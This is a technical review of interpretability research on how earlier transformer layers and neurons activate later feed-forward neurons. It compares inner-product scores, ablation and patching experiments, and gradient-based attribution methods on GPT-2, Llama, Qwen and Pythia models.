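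Yu then examined "The capital of France is", comparing the score of "Paris" with those of "London", another capital, and "Bordeaux", another French city. Attention layers 12 to 15 separated "Paris" from "London", using what they collected from the position of "France". Feed-forward layers 11 to 13 separated "Paris" from "Bordeaux". Most of the helpful neurons there favoured words related to cities. According to the inner products, the main source for these neurons was what attention layers 9 to 11 had collected from "capital".

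Yu also subtracted each earlier layer's output from an attention layer's input and recomputed that attention layer's output. Almost every subtraction changed the result. When Yu kept the attention weights fixed, the embedding of "France" mattered more than any other vector. Most earlier layers therefore seem to have affected which positions the attention heads attended to more than what the heads copied from those positions. An inner product with a head's value weights would miss that effect.

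### Value neurons and query neurons

Yu and Ananiadou applied the method to larger models and to six kinds of answers: languages, capitals, countries, colours, numbers and months. They took trivia questions from the TriviaQA dataset and kept those where the correct answer was among the model's ten most likely next words and ranked above other words of its kind. This left 1,350 sentences for GPT2-large and 3,141 for Llama-7B.

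They first looked for value neurons, whose outputs directly raise the probability of the correct answer $w$. If $x$ is the stream that the neuron reads, $a$ its activation and $v$ its output direction, its score is

$$\mathrm{Imp} = \log p(w \mid x + a v) - \log p(w \mid x)$$

These probabilities come from applying the model's last step, which turns the final stream into a score for each word, to a stream from partway through the model. Suppose the vocabulary has four words with scores of 1, 2, 3 and 4. The first word's probability is 3.2%. A neuron that adds 3 to the first score and 1 to each of the others raises that probability to 19.7%, so its importance for that word is 1.81. A neuron that adds 6 to the first score and 4 to each of the others has the same importance, because only the differences between scores affect the probabilities.

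This score worked better than the seven alternatives tested. Removing the ten feed-forward neurons with the highest scores lowered the average probability of the correct answer from 7.1% to 3.4% in GPT2-large and from 21.5% to 9.2% in Llama-7B. The highest-scoring neurons were all in later layers (17 to 31 in Llama-7B).

The score is low for neurons that affect the answer only by activating later neurons. Yu and Ananiadou call these query neurons, and find them by taking the inner product of each earlier neuron's output with a value neuron's input direction. They are unrelated to the query vectors in attention layers. A neuron can be both a value neuron and a query neuron. A whole layer can also be a value layer, a query layer, or both. A query layer's output has large inner products with the value neurons' input directions.

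### The layers that feed the feed-forward value neurons

For each kind of answer, Yu and Ananiadou ranked the layers by their inner products with the 100 strongest feed-forward value neurons. These are the top five, with A for an attention layer and F for a feed-forward layer:

| Answer | GPT2-large (layers 0–35) | Llama-7B (layers 0–31) |
|---|---|---|
| Language | A26, A22, A19, F26, A17 | F21, A16, A19, F18, A18 |
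| Capital | A26, A22, A19, A17, F25 | A18, A16, F23, A19, F17 |
| Country | A26, A22, A17, A19, A23 | A16, A18, A21, A19, F21 |
| Colour | F26, F29, A26, F28, F25 | F20, F21, A15, A17, A18 |
| Number | F26, F23, F27, A22, F25 | F19, F21, F22, F16, A18 |
| Month | A17, A22, F23, A26, F26 | A16, A19, F18, A21, A17 |

Yu and Ananiadou conclude that attention in the middle and later layers mainly activates the feed-forward value neurons. That fits the results for countries well, but not those for colours or numbers. Across the top-ten lists, attention layers fill 66 of the 120 places, only slightly more than half. The lists are more consistent in depth. All but one of the listed layers are at layer 17 or later in GPT2-large and layer 12 or later in Llama-7B. The exception is feed-forward layer 0 of GPT2-large, in tenth place for numbers.

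A layer can only contribute to neurons that come after it, so the first layers of GPT2-large can contribute to all 100 value neurons, while attention layer 26 cannot contribute to those in layers 17 to 25. The early layers therefore rank low because they wrote less along these neurons' input directions, at least at the last position, where the model predicts the answer. They could still matter a great deal by determining what the attention layers bring to that position.

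The ranking adds up inner products from neurons in different layers but leaves out the normalisation scale, which may have affected the order. If the residual stream grows with depth, this gives neurons in later layers too much weight. In Llama-7B, each gated neuron takes two inner products with the residual stream, and the ranking may include only one of them.

Several of the top query layers also contribute directly to the answer. For languages, capitals and countries, these include attention layers 19, 22 and 26 in GPT2-large and 16, 18, 19 and 21 in Llama-7B. This may be because some value neurons are activated by a direction close to the one that represents the answer. Any layer that added the answer's direction to the residual stream would then also activate these neurons, which would add more of it.

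### What feeds the attention value neurons

Yu and Ananiadou count each dimension of an attention head as a neuron, so attention layers have value neurons too. They ranked the layers again for the 200 strongest of these, and this time feed-forward layers dominated the ranking.

In GPT2-large, feed-forward layer 0 ranked first for all six kinds of answers, and layer 1 ranked second for five of them. In Llama-7B, the top layer was between 14 and 24 for every kind, and for capitals the top ten were all between layers 16 and 28. Yu and Ananiadou's summary, that shallow and middle feed-forward layers activate the attention neurons, describes GPT2-large better than Llama-7B.

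They then scored feed-forward neurons at every position in the sentence by summing their inner products with the attention neurons' input directions, weighted by each attention neuron's importance. The highest-scoring query neurons differed greatly between questions. In Llama-7B, only one query neuron was among the top 300 for more than half of the questions about capitals, compared with 18 value neurons. In *NEAT*, Kavuri, Shroff and Mishra (2025) raise a similar concern. They consider the value-neuron score effective for a single input but not for finding neurons that represent a general concept.

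The query neurons were also hard to interpret. When Yu and Ananiadou turned the value neurons' output directions into lists of words, most lists were clearly related to the answer. For example, one neuron in layer 29 of GPT2-large gave "Chile", "Nicaragua", "Finland" and other countries. Yu and Ananiadou found only a few query neurons with such lists, including one in layer 7 of Llama-7B whose top words were "Belgium", "Ireland" and "Vienna".

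Their later study of arithmetic suggests a reason. On the prompt "3+5=", Yu and Ananiadou examined a neuron in layer 12 of Llama-7B whose top words were meaningless, such as "rd" and "quarters". When they multiplied its output direction by the weights of attention layer 15, the top words became "III", "three" and "triple". The embedding of "3" behaved the same way. Later attention layers can use these vectors, but the vectors become readable as words only after an attention layer has transformed them.

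### What the removal experiment tested

The main evidence for query neurons comes from removing them. For each sentence, Yu and Ananiadou set the weights of the 1,000 highest-scoring query neurons to zero and ran the model again. The probability of the correct answer fell by an average of 95% in both models. Removing 1,000 random neurons lowered it by about 1%.

This is strong evidence that the answer depends on these neurons, but it does not test the table above. Yu and Ananiadou selected the 1,000 neurons for their inner products with attention value neurons, not feed-forward ones. They also measured only the answer and did not report how far the value neurons' activations fell, so the experiment cannot show that the query neurons affected the answer by activating the value neurons.

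The removed neurons could have affected the answer in other ways. A head's output depends on where it attends and what it collects there. *Every Component Is a Lookup* assigns credit for the two separately, but the query-neuron score covers only what the head collects. Removing 1,000 neurons changes both, and Yu's experiment on "France" suggests that where heads attend can matter more for most earlier layers. The neurons may also supply information that many parts of the model need, in which case removing them would make the answer worse even if the value neurons were not involved.

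The table could be tested directly by removing the output of one top-ranked layer, such as attention layer 26 in GPT2-large, and measuring the activations of the 100 feed-forward value neurons. Repeating this with low-ranked layers would show whether removing higher-ranked layers reduces activation more.

### Are random neurons a fair control?

Random neurons are a weak control because they differ from the query neurons in more than their inner products. A query neuron's score includes its activation, so the top 1,000 are mostly neurons that write a lot on the sentence being tested. GPT2-large has 184,320 feed-forward neurons, many of which write very little on any given sentence, so removing a random 0.5% of them might do little harm whatever the query neurons do.

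The two groups are also spread differently across layers. A random sample from the whole of GPT2-large includes about 28 neurons from each layer, while the query neurons probably include many more from the first few. *We found an neuron in GPT 2*, a post discussed below, quotes the researcher Neel Nanda's observation that removing the first feed-forward layer of GPT-2 small ruins the model's performance. His best guess is that this layer acts as an extension of the embedding, which later layers use to identify the words. Removing many of that layer's most active neurons could therefore damage the model's representation of the question.

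Some of the results count against these objections. In Llama-7B, the first layers did not dominate the ranking, yet the probability fell just as much. When Yu and Ananiadou compared their eight scores, they also removed the ten feed-forward neurons with the largest outputs, measured as activation times the length of the output direction. This slightly raised the probability of the correct answer, from 7.1% to 8.1% in GPT2-large and from 21.5% to 22.6% in Llama-7B. A large output is therefore not enough to make a neuron important for the answer, though removing ten neurons is a much milder test than removing 1,000.

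Yu and Ananiadou used a better control for attention heads. They removed the top 1% of heads for one kind of answer, then tested the model on both that kind and others. Answers of the same kind lost about half their probability (53% in GPT2-large and 48% in Llama-7B), while unrelated kinds lost less than 10%. The same test would be informative for query neurons. If removing the query neurons for a question about months also made the model much worse at questions about capitals, general damage would be the more likely explanation. Another good control would be to remove neurons from the same layers with equally large outputs but inner products near zero, since these would differ from the query neurons mainly in the property the method is meant to measure.

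The arithmetic study provides partial evidence. Yu and Ananiadou removed 1,953 neurons from layers 0 to 15 of Llama-7B, and accuracy on one-digit addition and subtraction fell by 53.9%. Removing the same number of random neurons from the same layers lowered it by 2.6%, so depth alone doesn't explain the difference, though the neurons' activity might. Yu and Ananiadou chose the 1,953 neurons because their output directions, once transformed by an attention layer, gave words for numbers or operations, not because of their inner products with value neurons.

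### Measuring the later neurons directly

The arithmetic study also contains the measurement that is missing from the work on facts. Yu and Ananiadou removed each of Llama-7B's 1,024 attention heads in turn and tested the model on arithmetic with two-digit numbers. Most heads hardly mattered, but without head 22 in layer 17, accuracy on addition fell from 96.8% to 42.9%. They then measured how removing this head changed the activations of later feed-forward neurons. For "3+5=", the three most affected neurons all favour words such as "eight" and "8":

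| Neuron | Activation in the original model | Activation without the head |
|---|---:|---:|
| Layer 19, neuron 5769 | 3.79 | 1.28 |
| Layer 25, neuron 7164 | 8.44 | 2.08 |
| Layer 28, neuron 3696 | 6.21 | 0.95 |

Across all the one-digit problems, the activations of the ten most important neurons fell by 77%. The drop is partly due to selection, because Yu and Ananiadou picked the neurons whose importance changed most when they removed the head, and a neuron's importance depends on its activation. The finding is more convincing because the model's answers also depend on the neurons that respond most to the head. Removing the 99 most affected neurons from the intact model reduced its accuracy by 100%, while removing all the other feed-forward neurons in layers 17 to 31, about 165,000 of them, reduced it by only 3.9%.

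In the "3+5=" example, the output directions of the earlier neurons had large inner products with the input directions of the later ones. This suggests a chain in which the neuron in layer 19 helps activate those in layers 25 and 28. To test whether such chains are common, Yu and Ananiadou removed only the lowest of the important neurons in each problem. The activations of the top 99 neurons fell by 15.8%, and those of the top ten by 4.4%.

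Of the experiments in the two studies, this second one comes closest to testing whether one feed-forward neuron drives another. The later neurons were not selected for their response to the removed one, so the selection did not guarantee the fall. But Yu and Ananiadou give no figure for removing a random neuron from the same layer, and they measured total effects, not direct ones. They also did not check whether the fall was largest in the neurons with the largest inner products, a question researchers took up in 2026.

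### Questions with two steps

*Back Attention* (Yu, Belinkov and Ananiadou, 2025) extended the query-neuron score to show where in a sentence the contributions arise. It kept a separate score for each position, whereas earlier work had summed the scores over all positions. Using 889 questions of the form "Mozart's mother is", it scored the feed-forward neurons of Llama2-7B by their inner products with the 300 most important attention neurons.

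The highest-scoring neurons were at the name, the relation word ("mother") and the last position, generally in layers just before the attention neurons they feed. They were in lower layers at the name than at the other two positions. The residual stream at "Mozart's" is the same whether the next word is "mother" or "father", so neurons there can only supply general information about Mozart, and the model has to choose between "Maria" and "Leopold" at a later position. Activation patching of whole layers also identified these three positions, but it doesn't test the scores of individual neurons.

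A large score does not necessarily favour the right answer. On 568 questions such as "Mozart's mother's spouse is", the model preferred the correct person in 52.3% of cases and the intermediate person, here the mother, in 42.4%. The contributions from the first relation word ("mother" in this example) were larger when the model got the answer wrong. Yu and colleagues explain that the late layers at that position already hold the mother's name, so attention layers that collect this information raise her name more than the spouse's.

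Inner products also have a practical use in model editing. *ACE* (2025), a method for changing facts a model uses in multi-step questions, ranks query neurons and query layers by inner products. As with ROME, a successful edit would be weak evidence that the chosen layers normally drive the value neurons.

### A neuron for the word "an"

*We found an neuron in GPT 2* applies the same calculation to a single neuron. The post examines the choice between "a" and "an", which is a matter of grammar, not fact. Given a prompt about picking an apple, GPT-2 large gave "an" a probability of 64%. When the researchers replaced "apple" with "lemon", the model predicted "a".

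Copying the activation of neuron 892 in feed-forward layer 31 from the "apple" run into the "lemon" run recovered 50% of the difference in scores between "an" and "a". Copying the whole layer's activations recovered 49%, so the layer's other neurons added nothing to the recovery overall. In a varied collection of about 10 million tokens, the model was also more likely to predict "an" when the neuron's activation was higher.

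To see what activates the neuron, the researchers plotted the inner product of its input direction with the residual stream after each layer. They report in a comment under *We found an neuron in GPT 2* that the curve began to rise at layer 16 and that no single layer stood out, which is partly why they did not investigate further. With many modest contributions, they would have had to test combinations of layers rather than ablate one obvious candidate.

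The curve also jumped after feed-forward layer 31, but this jump cannot have helped activate the neuron, which had already taken its input from the stream. The researchers attribute the jump almost entirely to the neuron's own output. The neuron adds a vector close to the embedding of "an" to the stream, and its input direction is also similar to that embedding, though less so. It therefore strengthens a signal already in the stream, as the value neurons in factual questions may do.

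The curve doesn't show which layers supply the neuron with information about the apple. Patching the attention layers suggested that this information reached the end of the prompt mainly at layer 26, ten layers after the curve began to rise. The earlier part of the rise may come from layers that prepare the model to output an article, whether "a" or "an", which they would also do if the fruit were a lemon. Subtracting the curve for the "lemon" prompt would remove the part common to both prompts.

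## How well do inner products predict the result of an intervention?

Two studies from 2026 compared scores built from inner products with the results of interventions across whole models. In the first, researchers kept 5 to 10% of a neuron's inputs, chosen by such a score, and replaced the rest with their averages, which preserved most of the neuron's pattern of activity. In the second, a component's score predicted fairly well how much worse the model's predictions became without it. Neither study measured how removing one component changes one neuron when the outputs of the layers in between can also change.

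### Scoring a neuron's inputs

In *Sparse Inter-Layer Dependencies of Transformer FFN Neurons*, Knittel and Pfister asked how many earlier units determine a feed-forward neuron's activation. These units are earlier feed-forward neurons and the individual dimensions of the vectors that attention layers collect. Each unit has its own activation and output direction. The study covered every feed-forward neuron in four sizes of GPT-2 and in Qwen2.5-0.5B.

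The score for unit $k$ as an input to neuron $i$ is the variance of its direct contribution across many tokens:

$$R_{k \to i} = \mathrm{Var}\!\left(\frac{a_k \,(w_i \cdot \bar{v}_k)}{s}\right) = (w_i \cdot \bar{v}_k)^2 \; \mathrm{Var}\!\left(\frac{a_k}{s}\right)$$

Because the virtual weight $w_i \cdot \bar{v}_k$ is fixed, its square factors out of the variance. The remaining variance doesn't depend on the later neuron, so one estimate per unit is enough to score every pair in the model.

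A unit with a virtual weight of 0.5 and a normalised activation with a standard deviation of 2 scores 1. A unit with a virtual weight of 2 scores only 0.04 if its normalised activation has a standard deviation of 0.1. A unit that contributes 3 on every token scores zero, because it acts like part of the neuron's bias.

The score measures each unit separately, but the variance of a sum also depends on how its parts vary together. In the four-component example, C wrote the exact opposite of A. If that happened on every text, both could have high scores even though together they would never change the neuron's reading. Low-scoring units can also matter more as a group than their scores suggest. If 100 units each have a variance of 1, their sum has a variance of 100 if they vary independently and 10,000 if they always rise and fall together.

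### Keeping the top few percent

For each neuron, Knittel and Pfister kept the actual activations of the highest-scoring units and gave all the others their average activation $\bar{a}_k$. The altered pre-activation is

$$\tilde{z}_i = \frac{1}{s}\left(w_i \cdot \bar{e} + \sum_{k \text{ kept}} a_k \,(w_i \cdot \bar{v}_k) + \sum_{k \text{ averaged}} \bar{a}_k \,(w_i \cdot \bar{v}_k)\right) + b_i$$

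where $\bar{e}$ is the centred embedding, which always stays in. We have left out the constant vectors from earlier layers' biases, which the method also leaves unchanged. The averages and variances came from one part of MiniPile, a varied collection of texts, and the test used a separate part.

The first measure of success was the correlation between a neuron's actual and altered pre-activations across tokens, averaged over the neurons in a layer. The second was the AUROC, which measures how well the altered pre-activation separates tokens on which the neuron's actual activation exceeds 0.5 from the rest. It is the probability that a randomly chosen active token has a higher altered pre-activation than a randomly chosen inactive one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

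With 10% of the units kept, correlations were strong and AUROC was high in all five models. With 5%, most layers still had an AUROC above 0.9. Results varied more between layers in Qwen2.5-0.5B than in GPT-2, and they were worse in Qwen's middle layers than in its early and late ones.

A few percent can still be a lot of units. A neuron in the last block has the following numbers of inputs:

| Model | Earlier units | 5% | 10% |
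|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-2 small | 43,008 | 2,150 | 4,301 |
| GPT-2 medium | 118,784 | 5,939 | 11,878 |
| GPT-2 large | 225,280 | 11,264 | 22,528 |
| GPT-2 XL | 377,600 | 18,880 | 37,760 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 133,376 | 6,669 | 13,338 |

Many of these units are inactive on any given token. To test how much this matters, Knittel and Pfister kept only the activations in the top 5% of each earlier layer's distribution and set the other neurons to their average inactive value. AUROC hardly changed in the middle layer of each model. If 10% of the units are relevant to a neuron and 5% of neurons are active, about 0.5% of earlier neurons are both relevant and active, or around 170 for the last block of GPT-2 small. The real number may be higher, because the score tends to be higher for units that are often or strongly active.

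An AUROC of 0.9 can also mean many false positives if the neuron is seldom active. Suppose it is active on 2% of tokens, and its altered pre-activations follow normal distributions with the same spread on active and inactive tokens. A threshold halfway between the two averages would select 82% of the active tokens and 18% of the inactive ones, so only about one in 12 selected tokens would be active.

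### Sufficient, but perhaps not necessary

This test resembles activation patching, but it doesn't rerun the model with altered values. The other layers don't respond to the change, and the normalisation scale comes from the unaltered run, so the test only repeats the arithmetic of direct contributions. It can't show whether inner products predict a neuron's response to a real intervention. It does show that a fairly small share of the contributions accounts for most of the variation, and that statistics from one set of texts can identify that share for another.

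The embedding makes the result harder to interpret. In the first block, activity patterns changed little even when only 1% of the units remained. But the only earlier units for a neuron in that block are the attention layer's outputs, and 1% of those is about eight units in GPT-2 small. Knittel and Pfister conclude that the embedding dominates these neurons' input. In later blocks, comparing the results with those from keeping only the embedding would show how much the selected units add.

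For the gated neurons in Qwen2.5-0.5B, the test covers only the gate reading and leaves out the up reading.

Even a perfect result wouldn't show that the units we kept are necessary. Suppose units P and Q always contribute equal amounts to a neuron and nothing else varies. If we keep P and replace Q's contribution with its average, the altered pre-activation varies only half as much as the real one. But the correlation between them is still 1, and the AUROC is also 1 because the order of the tokens hasn't changed. Keeping Q and averaging P would give the same scores.

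It would help to run the opposite experiment, averaging the top 5% and keeping the other 95%. If the two groups varied independently and the top group alone gave a correlation of 0.9, the rest alone would give about 0.44, because the squares of the two correlations would add to 1. A much higher correlation would mean that the rest carried much of the same information. Knittel and Pfister state that their results concern sufficiency, and that the shares they kept are upper limits, since a better selection might need fewer units.

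### Where the selected inputs come from

Knittel and Pfister also counted how many units in each earlier layer were among the top 15% for a typical neuron in each later layer. The layers just before a neuron usually contained a disproportionate share of these units. In GPT-2, units in the upper half of the model tended to be relevant to neurons across many later layers, while those in the lower half were relevant mainly to neurons in nearby layers. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, feed-forward neurons drew more on attention layers, especially in the early and middle parts of the model.

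Almost none of the first attention layer's units were selected in GPT-2 medium, GPT-2 XL or Qwen2.5-0.5B. The layer may still influence later neurons indirectly.

These counts are not comparable with the rankings of layers for factual answers, which summed contributions to 100 chosen neurons at the last position of a question. The new counts average over all neurons and ordinary text, and give a unit that barely makes the top 15% the same weight as the strongest one. A layer with a few very strong units could therefore contribute a lot despite a low count.

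### How much do the weights add?

Knittel and Pfister compared four rankings in the middle layer of every model to see what virtual weights and activation variance each add to the score. Virtual weights alone did nearly as well as the full score except in GPT-2 medium and Qwen2.5-0.5B, possibly because activation variances differ more between units in those two models.

Ranking by activation variance alone did much worse in every model. This ranking gives all neurons in a layer the same list of inputs, so its poor performance shows that different neurons depend on different inputs. Random selection also did badly. Even when it kept 25% of the units, AUROC was only about 0.70 to 0.86, which suggests that the choice of units matters even in a reasonably large sample.

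The variance-only ranking also ignores the length of a unit's output direction. A unit with a small activation may still write a long vector. Ranking units by activation variance times the squared length of the output direction would test more fairly whether the angle between the two directions matters.

### Masking every neuron at once

In a separate experiment, Knittel and Pfister applied each neuron's own selection in all feed-forward layers at once, so an error in one layer could now affect what later layers wrote. For Qwen2.5-0.5B, they restricted both readings of each gated neuron. Attention layers still read the complete stream.

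Perplexity stayed close to the original model's at moderate levels of masking. By contrast, replacing a random 25% of each neuron's inputs with averages already made predictions noticeably worse.

As the researchers kept fewer units, perplexity rose and the advantage over the variance-only ranking eventually narrowed. The advantage narrowed between 10% and 5% of the units for GPT-2 small and medium, at around 15% for GPT-2 large and XL, and between 25% and 15% for Qwen2.5-0.5B. So although keeping 5% preserved much of a neuron's activity in isolation, it was too little for most of these models as a whole. Small errors in many neurons accumulate over the layers. The measures used for single neurons can also miss errors in the size of an activation, as the example with P and Q showed.

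This is better evidence than the first test gave that the selected connections can support the model's normal computation. But perplexity averages over all predictions, so it may hide damage to a particular task, and it doesn't show whether any one neuron kept its usual activity. The largest model in the study had 1.5 billion parameters, far fewer than current large models have.

### Removing components from Pythia models

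The second study tested Unpack, the method that passes credit backwards from one component to the next. Before this backward pass, Unpack computes a simpler score that sums the sizes of a component's contributions to the pre-activations of all later feed-forward neurons, at every position. A similar score for attention sums the component's contributions to the numbers that determine where later heads attend.

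Unpack's developers subtracted one component's output from the inputs of all later feed-forward layers, ran the model on 200 sentences (7,967 tokens) and recorded the rise in perplexity. In separate runs, they subtracted it from the inputs of later attention layers instead. Unlike Knittel and Pfister's test of single neurons, this experiment let the subtraction affect the rest of the model.

For each layer, they compared the order of the components by score with their order by rise in perplexity. The rank correlation is 1 if the two orders are identical and 0 on average if they are unrelated. The table gives the averages over layers:

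| Model | Components removed | Feed-forward inputs | Attention inputs |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Pythia-160M | 56 | 0.96 | 0.72 |
| Pythia-410M | 116 | 0.91 | 0.82 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 116 | 0.86 | 0.73 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 156 | 0.87 | 0.73 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 156 | 0.90 | 0.86 |

A component in an early layer has more later neurons to contribute to, which alone may make both its score and its effect larger. Comparing components within a layer removes this difference because they all have the same later layers to act on, so the high correlations must have another explanation.

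Each layer supplied only five components, so swapping two neighbours in an otherwise perfect order lowers the correlation to 0.9. Most of the averages for feed-forward inputs correspond to about one such mistake per layer. A correlation of 0.9 in a single layer would be weak evidence, since a random order reaches at least that value about 4% of the time. But averages this high over 11 or more layers are very unlikely to be due to chance.

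The weaker results for attention make sense because a change in a head's input first alters where the head attends, and only then what it writes. The embedding stood out in the other set of runs, where subtracting it from the inputs of the feed-forward layers raised perplexity by more than 1,000 in every model. It is the only input that Knittel and Pfister never averaged, so their finding that a few percent of units suffice would probably look very different if they had.

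### The effect of choosing components with different scores

Unpack chose the five components from each layer to cover the range of scores rather than at random, which tends to raise the correlation. Suppose a component's effect equals its score plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1. If the scores have a standard deviation of 0.5, their correlation with the effects is 0.45. If the selected components' scores have a standard deviation of 2, the correlation is 0.89, even though the score is no more accurate.

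Results from Jantsch and colleagues show how much the choice of components matters. They used 200 sentences about names like Mary and John to compare their method's scores for all 1,024 attention heads of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with the results of activation patching. The rank correlation was 0.905 among heads with a clear causal effect, but only 0.39 over all heads, because about 900 of them had almost no effect and noise largely determined their order. Even so, 14 heads ranked in the top 20 by both measures.

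Their selection used the measured effects, while the Pythia selection used the scores, so the drop may differ in size. Still, the Pythia correlations are best read as evidence that the score separates strong components from weak ones. They are weaker evidence that it can rank components with similar scores.

### Would output size predict as well?

A component that writes a longer vector tends to make larger contributions to every neuron. The Unpack score adds up contributions to so many neurons that it may mostly measure this length. Suppose a feed-forward layer has $n$ neurons whose input directions have length 1 and point evenly in all $d$ dimensions of the stream. For a component that writes the vector $c$, the squared inner products add up to

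$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} (w_i \cdot c)^2 \approx \frac{n}{d}\,\lVert c \rVert^2$$

With four neurons per dimension, the sum is four times the squared length of $c$, whichever way $c$ points. Real input directions aren't spread so evenly, and the score doesn't have to use squares, so the direction of $c$ may still make some difference. One could test how much by ranking the same Pythia components by the length of their outputs and seeing whether the correlations fall.

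Results from other models suggest that activation size sometimes strongly predicts the effect of an intervention. Jantsch and colleagues tested rankings of components by removing the highest-ranked ones first and, separately, by restoring them first. They combined the results into a score that is high if removal quickly destroys the answer and restoration quickly brings it back. On the sentences about names, ranking attention heads by activation size scored 92.9, compared with 86.9 for their own method and 5.7 for random rankings. However, their method found the most important components sooner. On factual statements, their method scored 123.5, compared with 92.8 for activation size.

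Ranking feed-forward neurons by activation strength scored only about 27 on both tasks. In Yu and Ananiadou's experiments, too, removing the ten neurons with the largest outputs did not make the correct answer less likely. Size therefore seems to predict the effect of an intervention better for heads than for neurons.

An output's direction matters most for its effect on a single later neuron, because two vectors of equal length can contribute very different amounts to that neuron. Summing contributions over thousands of neurons hides this difference.

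### From perplexity to a single neuron

Even if direction turned out to matter for the Pythia results, a rise in perplexity could not show which neurons responded, because subtracting a component from the input of every later feed-forward layer disturbs all their neurons at once. The component may raise one neuron by 3 and lower another by 3. The score counts both contributions in the same way. The predictions might get worse because of either neuron, or neither.

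Perplexity also gives little weight to rare effects. If removing a component increases the prediction error by 2 nats on only 20 of the 7,967 tokens, the average error rises by just 0.005 nats. That increases perplexity by about 0.5%, even though the component may be the main input to a neuron that is active only on those tokens.

The two scores also differ for a component that writes the same large vector on every text. Its Unpack score is high, and removing it may do a lot of damage because later layers rely on it. Knittel and Pfister's method gives it a score of zero. The component helps set a neuron's usual level of activity but can't explain why the neuron is active on one text and inactive on another.

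A more direct test would be to run the model with one component removed and record the change in every later neuron's pre-activation. Researchers could then check whether the component's direct contribution to each neuron predicted the size and sign of the change. This would show how often indirect effects make the prediction wrong.

### Every layer or a few percent?

Yu concluded in 2023 that every earlier layer helps activate later feed-forward neurons, while Knittel and Pfister found that a few percent of the inputs suffice. These findings are compatible, partly because Yu summed each layer's output, whereas Knittel and Pfister counted individual inputs. For a neuron in the last block of GPT-2 small, 5% of the inputs is 2,150, and these could come from all 23 earlier attention and feed-forward layers, with an average of 93 from each.

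Yu also summed over many neurons, whereas Knittel and Pfister chose a separate set of inputs for each neuron. A unit that is irrelevant to one neuron may be among the most important for another, so the sets for thousands of neurons can together include units throughout the model, even if each set is small.

The discarded units can also matter, because they still contribute their averages and their variation can add up. Suppose the contributions of all units vary independently, with a standard deviation of 1 for each of the 2,150 kept units and 0.1 for each of the other 40,858. The kept units then account for 84% of the variance, and their sum has a correlation of 0.92 with the full sum. But the combined contribution of the other units has a standard deviation of about 20, compared with 1 for any single kept unit.

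*Sparsely connected cross layer transcoders*, a LessWrong post, describes a similar pattern in the features that sparse autoencoders learn. Each feature is typically slightly sensitive to many features in earlier layers. The post describes these weak connections as an obstacle to understanding how one layer's features produce the next, and explores ways to train features with fewer of them.

Arora and colleagues needed only about 200 neurons to reproduce a model's choice of verb, and they conclude that neurons are as sparse a basis as the features of sparse autoencoders. They counted the neurons needed for one kind of output, so we can't infer from their result how many inputs each of those neurons has. Each one could still add up small contributions from thousands of other neurons.

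## How are indirect routes and nonlinear steps handled?

A direct contribution covers only the direct path from a component to a neuron. To include routes through the layers in between, most methods use gradients, which measure how fast the neuron's value changes when a component's output changes slightly. Along the direct path, gradients give the same numbers as inner products. Other routes pass through nonlinear steps, and the methods differ mainly in how they make those steps linear.

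### From inner products to gradients

The gradient of a pre-activation with respect to a component's output is a vector with one slope for each entry of that output. If we hold the normalisation scale fixed and ignore all other routes, the formula for the pre-activation gives

$$\frac{\partial z}{\partial \bar{c}_i} = \frac{w}{s}$$

The inner product of this gradient with $\bar{c}_i$ is $w \cdot \bar{c}_i / s$, which is the direct contribution.

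Now suppose a later component $j$ reads what component $i$ wrote. Let $J$ be the matrix of slopes that describes how $j$'s output changes with $i$'s. The gradient gains a second term for the indirect route:

$$\frac{dz}{d\bar{c}_i} = \frac{w}{s} + J^{\top} \frac{w}{s}$$

In the four-component example, we supposed that C writes the exact opposite of what A wrote. Then $J$ is minus the identity matrix, the two terms cancel, and A's score is zero, the same as its total effect at a fixed scale. The two match exactly because C is linear here. In a real feed-forward layer, the slopes vary with the layer's input, and the gradient uses only the slopes at the input it received in that run.

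Normalisation is one of these nonlinear steps. Software that computes gradients automatically lets the scale vary unless told otherwise, and this changes the scores. The last column shows how far the pre-activation really falls when we remove one component, leave the others unchanged and recompute the scale:

| Component | Gradient score, scale fixed | Gradient score, scale varying | Fall when removed |
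|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 2.53 | 0.63 | 2.16 |
| B | 2.53 | 0.25 | 0.97 |
| C | −2.53 | −0.63 | −0.13 |
| D | 1.26 | −0.25 | −0.21 |
| Sum | 3.79 | 0 | |

When the scale varies, the scores add up to zero on every text, because lengthening the whole stream doesn't change the normalised reading. These scores therefore can't divide up the pre-activation. Neither the fixed-scale nor the varying-scale scores reliably predict what removal does, though the fixed scale comes closer for A and the varying scale comes closer for the other three.

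### Attribution patching

Activation patching needs a separate run for each component. According to Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, a text of 1,024 tokens gives the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla 2.7 billion neuron activations to test. Attribution patching, which Neel Nanda proposed, estimates all the effects at once from a run on each of the two texts and one backward pass, the calculation that produces the gradients:

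$$\hat{\Delta}_i = (c_i' - c_i) \cdot \frac{dM}{dc_i}$$

As before, $c_i$ and $c_i'$ are the component's outputs on the two texts, and $M$ is whatever the researcher measures, such as a neuron's pre-activation or the score of an answer. Edge attribution patching applies the same estimate to a single connection between two components, as *CircuitKIT* (2026) explains.

The gradient estimate fails where a function is nearly flat. Suppose a GELU neuron on the route has a pre-activation of −3 on the clean text and 2 on the contrasting text, so its activation rises by 1.96. The slope of GELU at −3 is about −0.01, so for this increase of 5 in the pre-activation, the gradient predicts a change of only −0.06 and the route appears not to matter.

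The attention pattern has flat regions too, because a head that already gives nearly all its attention to one token hardly responds to small changes. Kramár and colleagues found that many of the components that attribution patching missed in Pythia-12B were queries and keys, the vectors that determine where a head attends. They fix this by computing the new attention pattern exactly and using the gradient only for the steps after it.

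Kramár and colleagues also found errors where direct and indirect effects nearly cancel. If the direct effect is −2.53 and the indirect effect is 2.40, the total is −0.13. Overestimating the indirect effect by 5% changes the total to −0.01, which moves a component with a modest effect to the bottom of the ranking. To find such components, they block the gradient at one layer at a time, which breaks the cancellation, and average the sizes of the resulting estimates. This takes one backward pass per layer.

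### Averaging the gradient along a path

Integrated gradients deals with flat regions by measuring the slope at many points between the two values and taking the average:

$$\Delta_i = (c_i' - c_i) \cdot \int_0^1 \frac{dM}{dc_i}\bigg|_{c_i + t(c_i' - c_i)} dt$$

For the GELU neuron whose input goes from −3 to 2, the average slope is 0.39, and multiplying it by the input change of 5 gives the correct output change of 1.96. If only one component changes and the rest of the model responds, the integral equals the result of activation patching. In practice, researchers sum over a few points, often ten, so a small error remains if the slope changes sharply between them.

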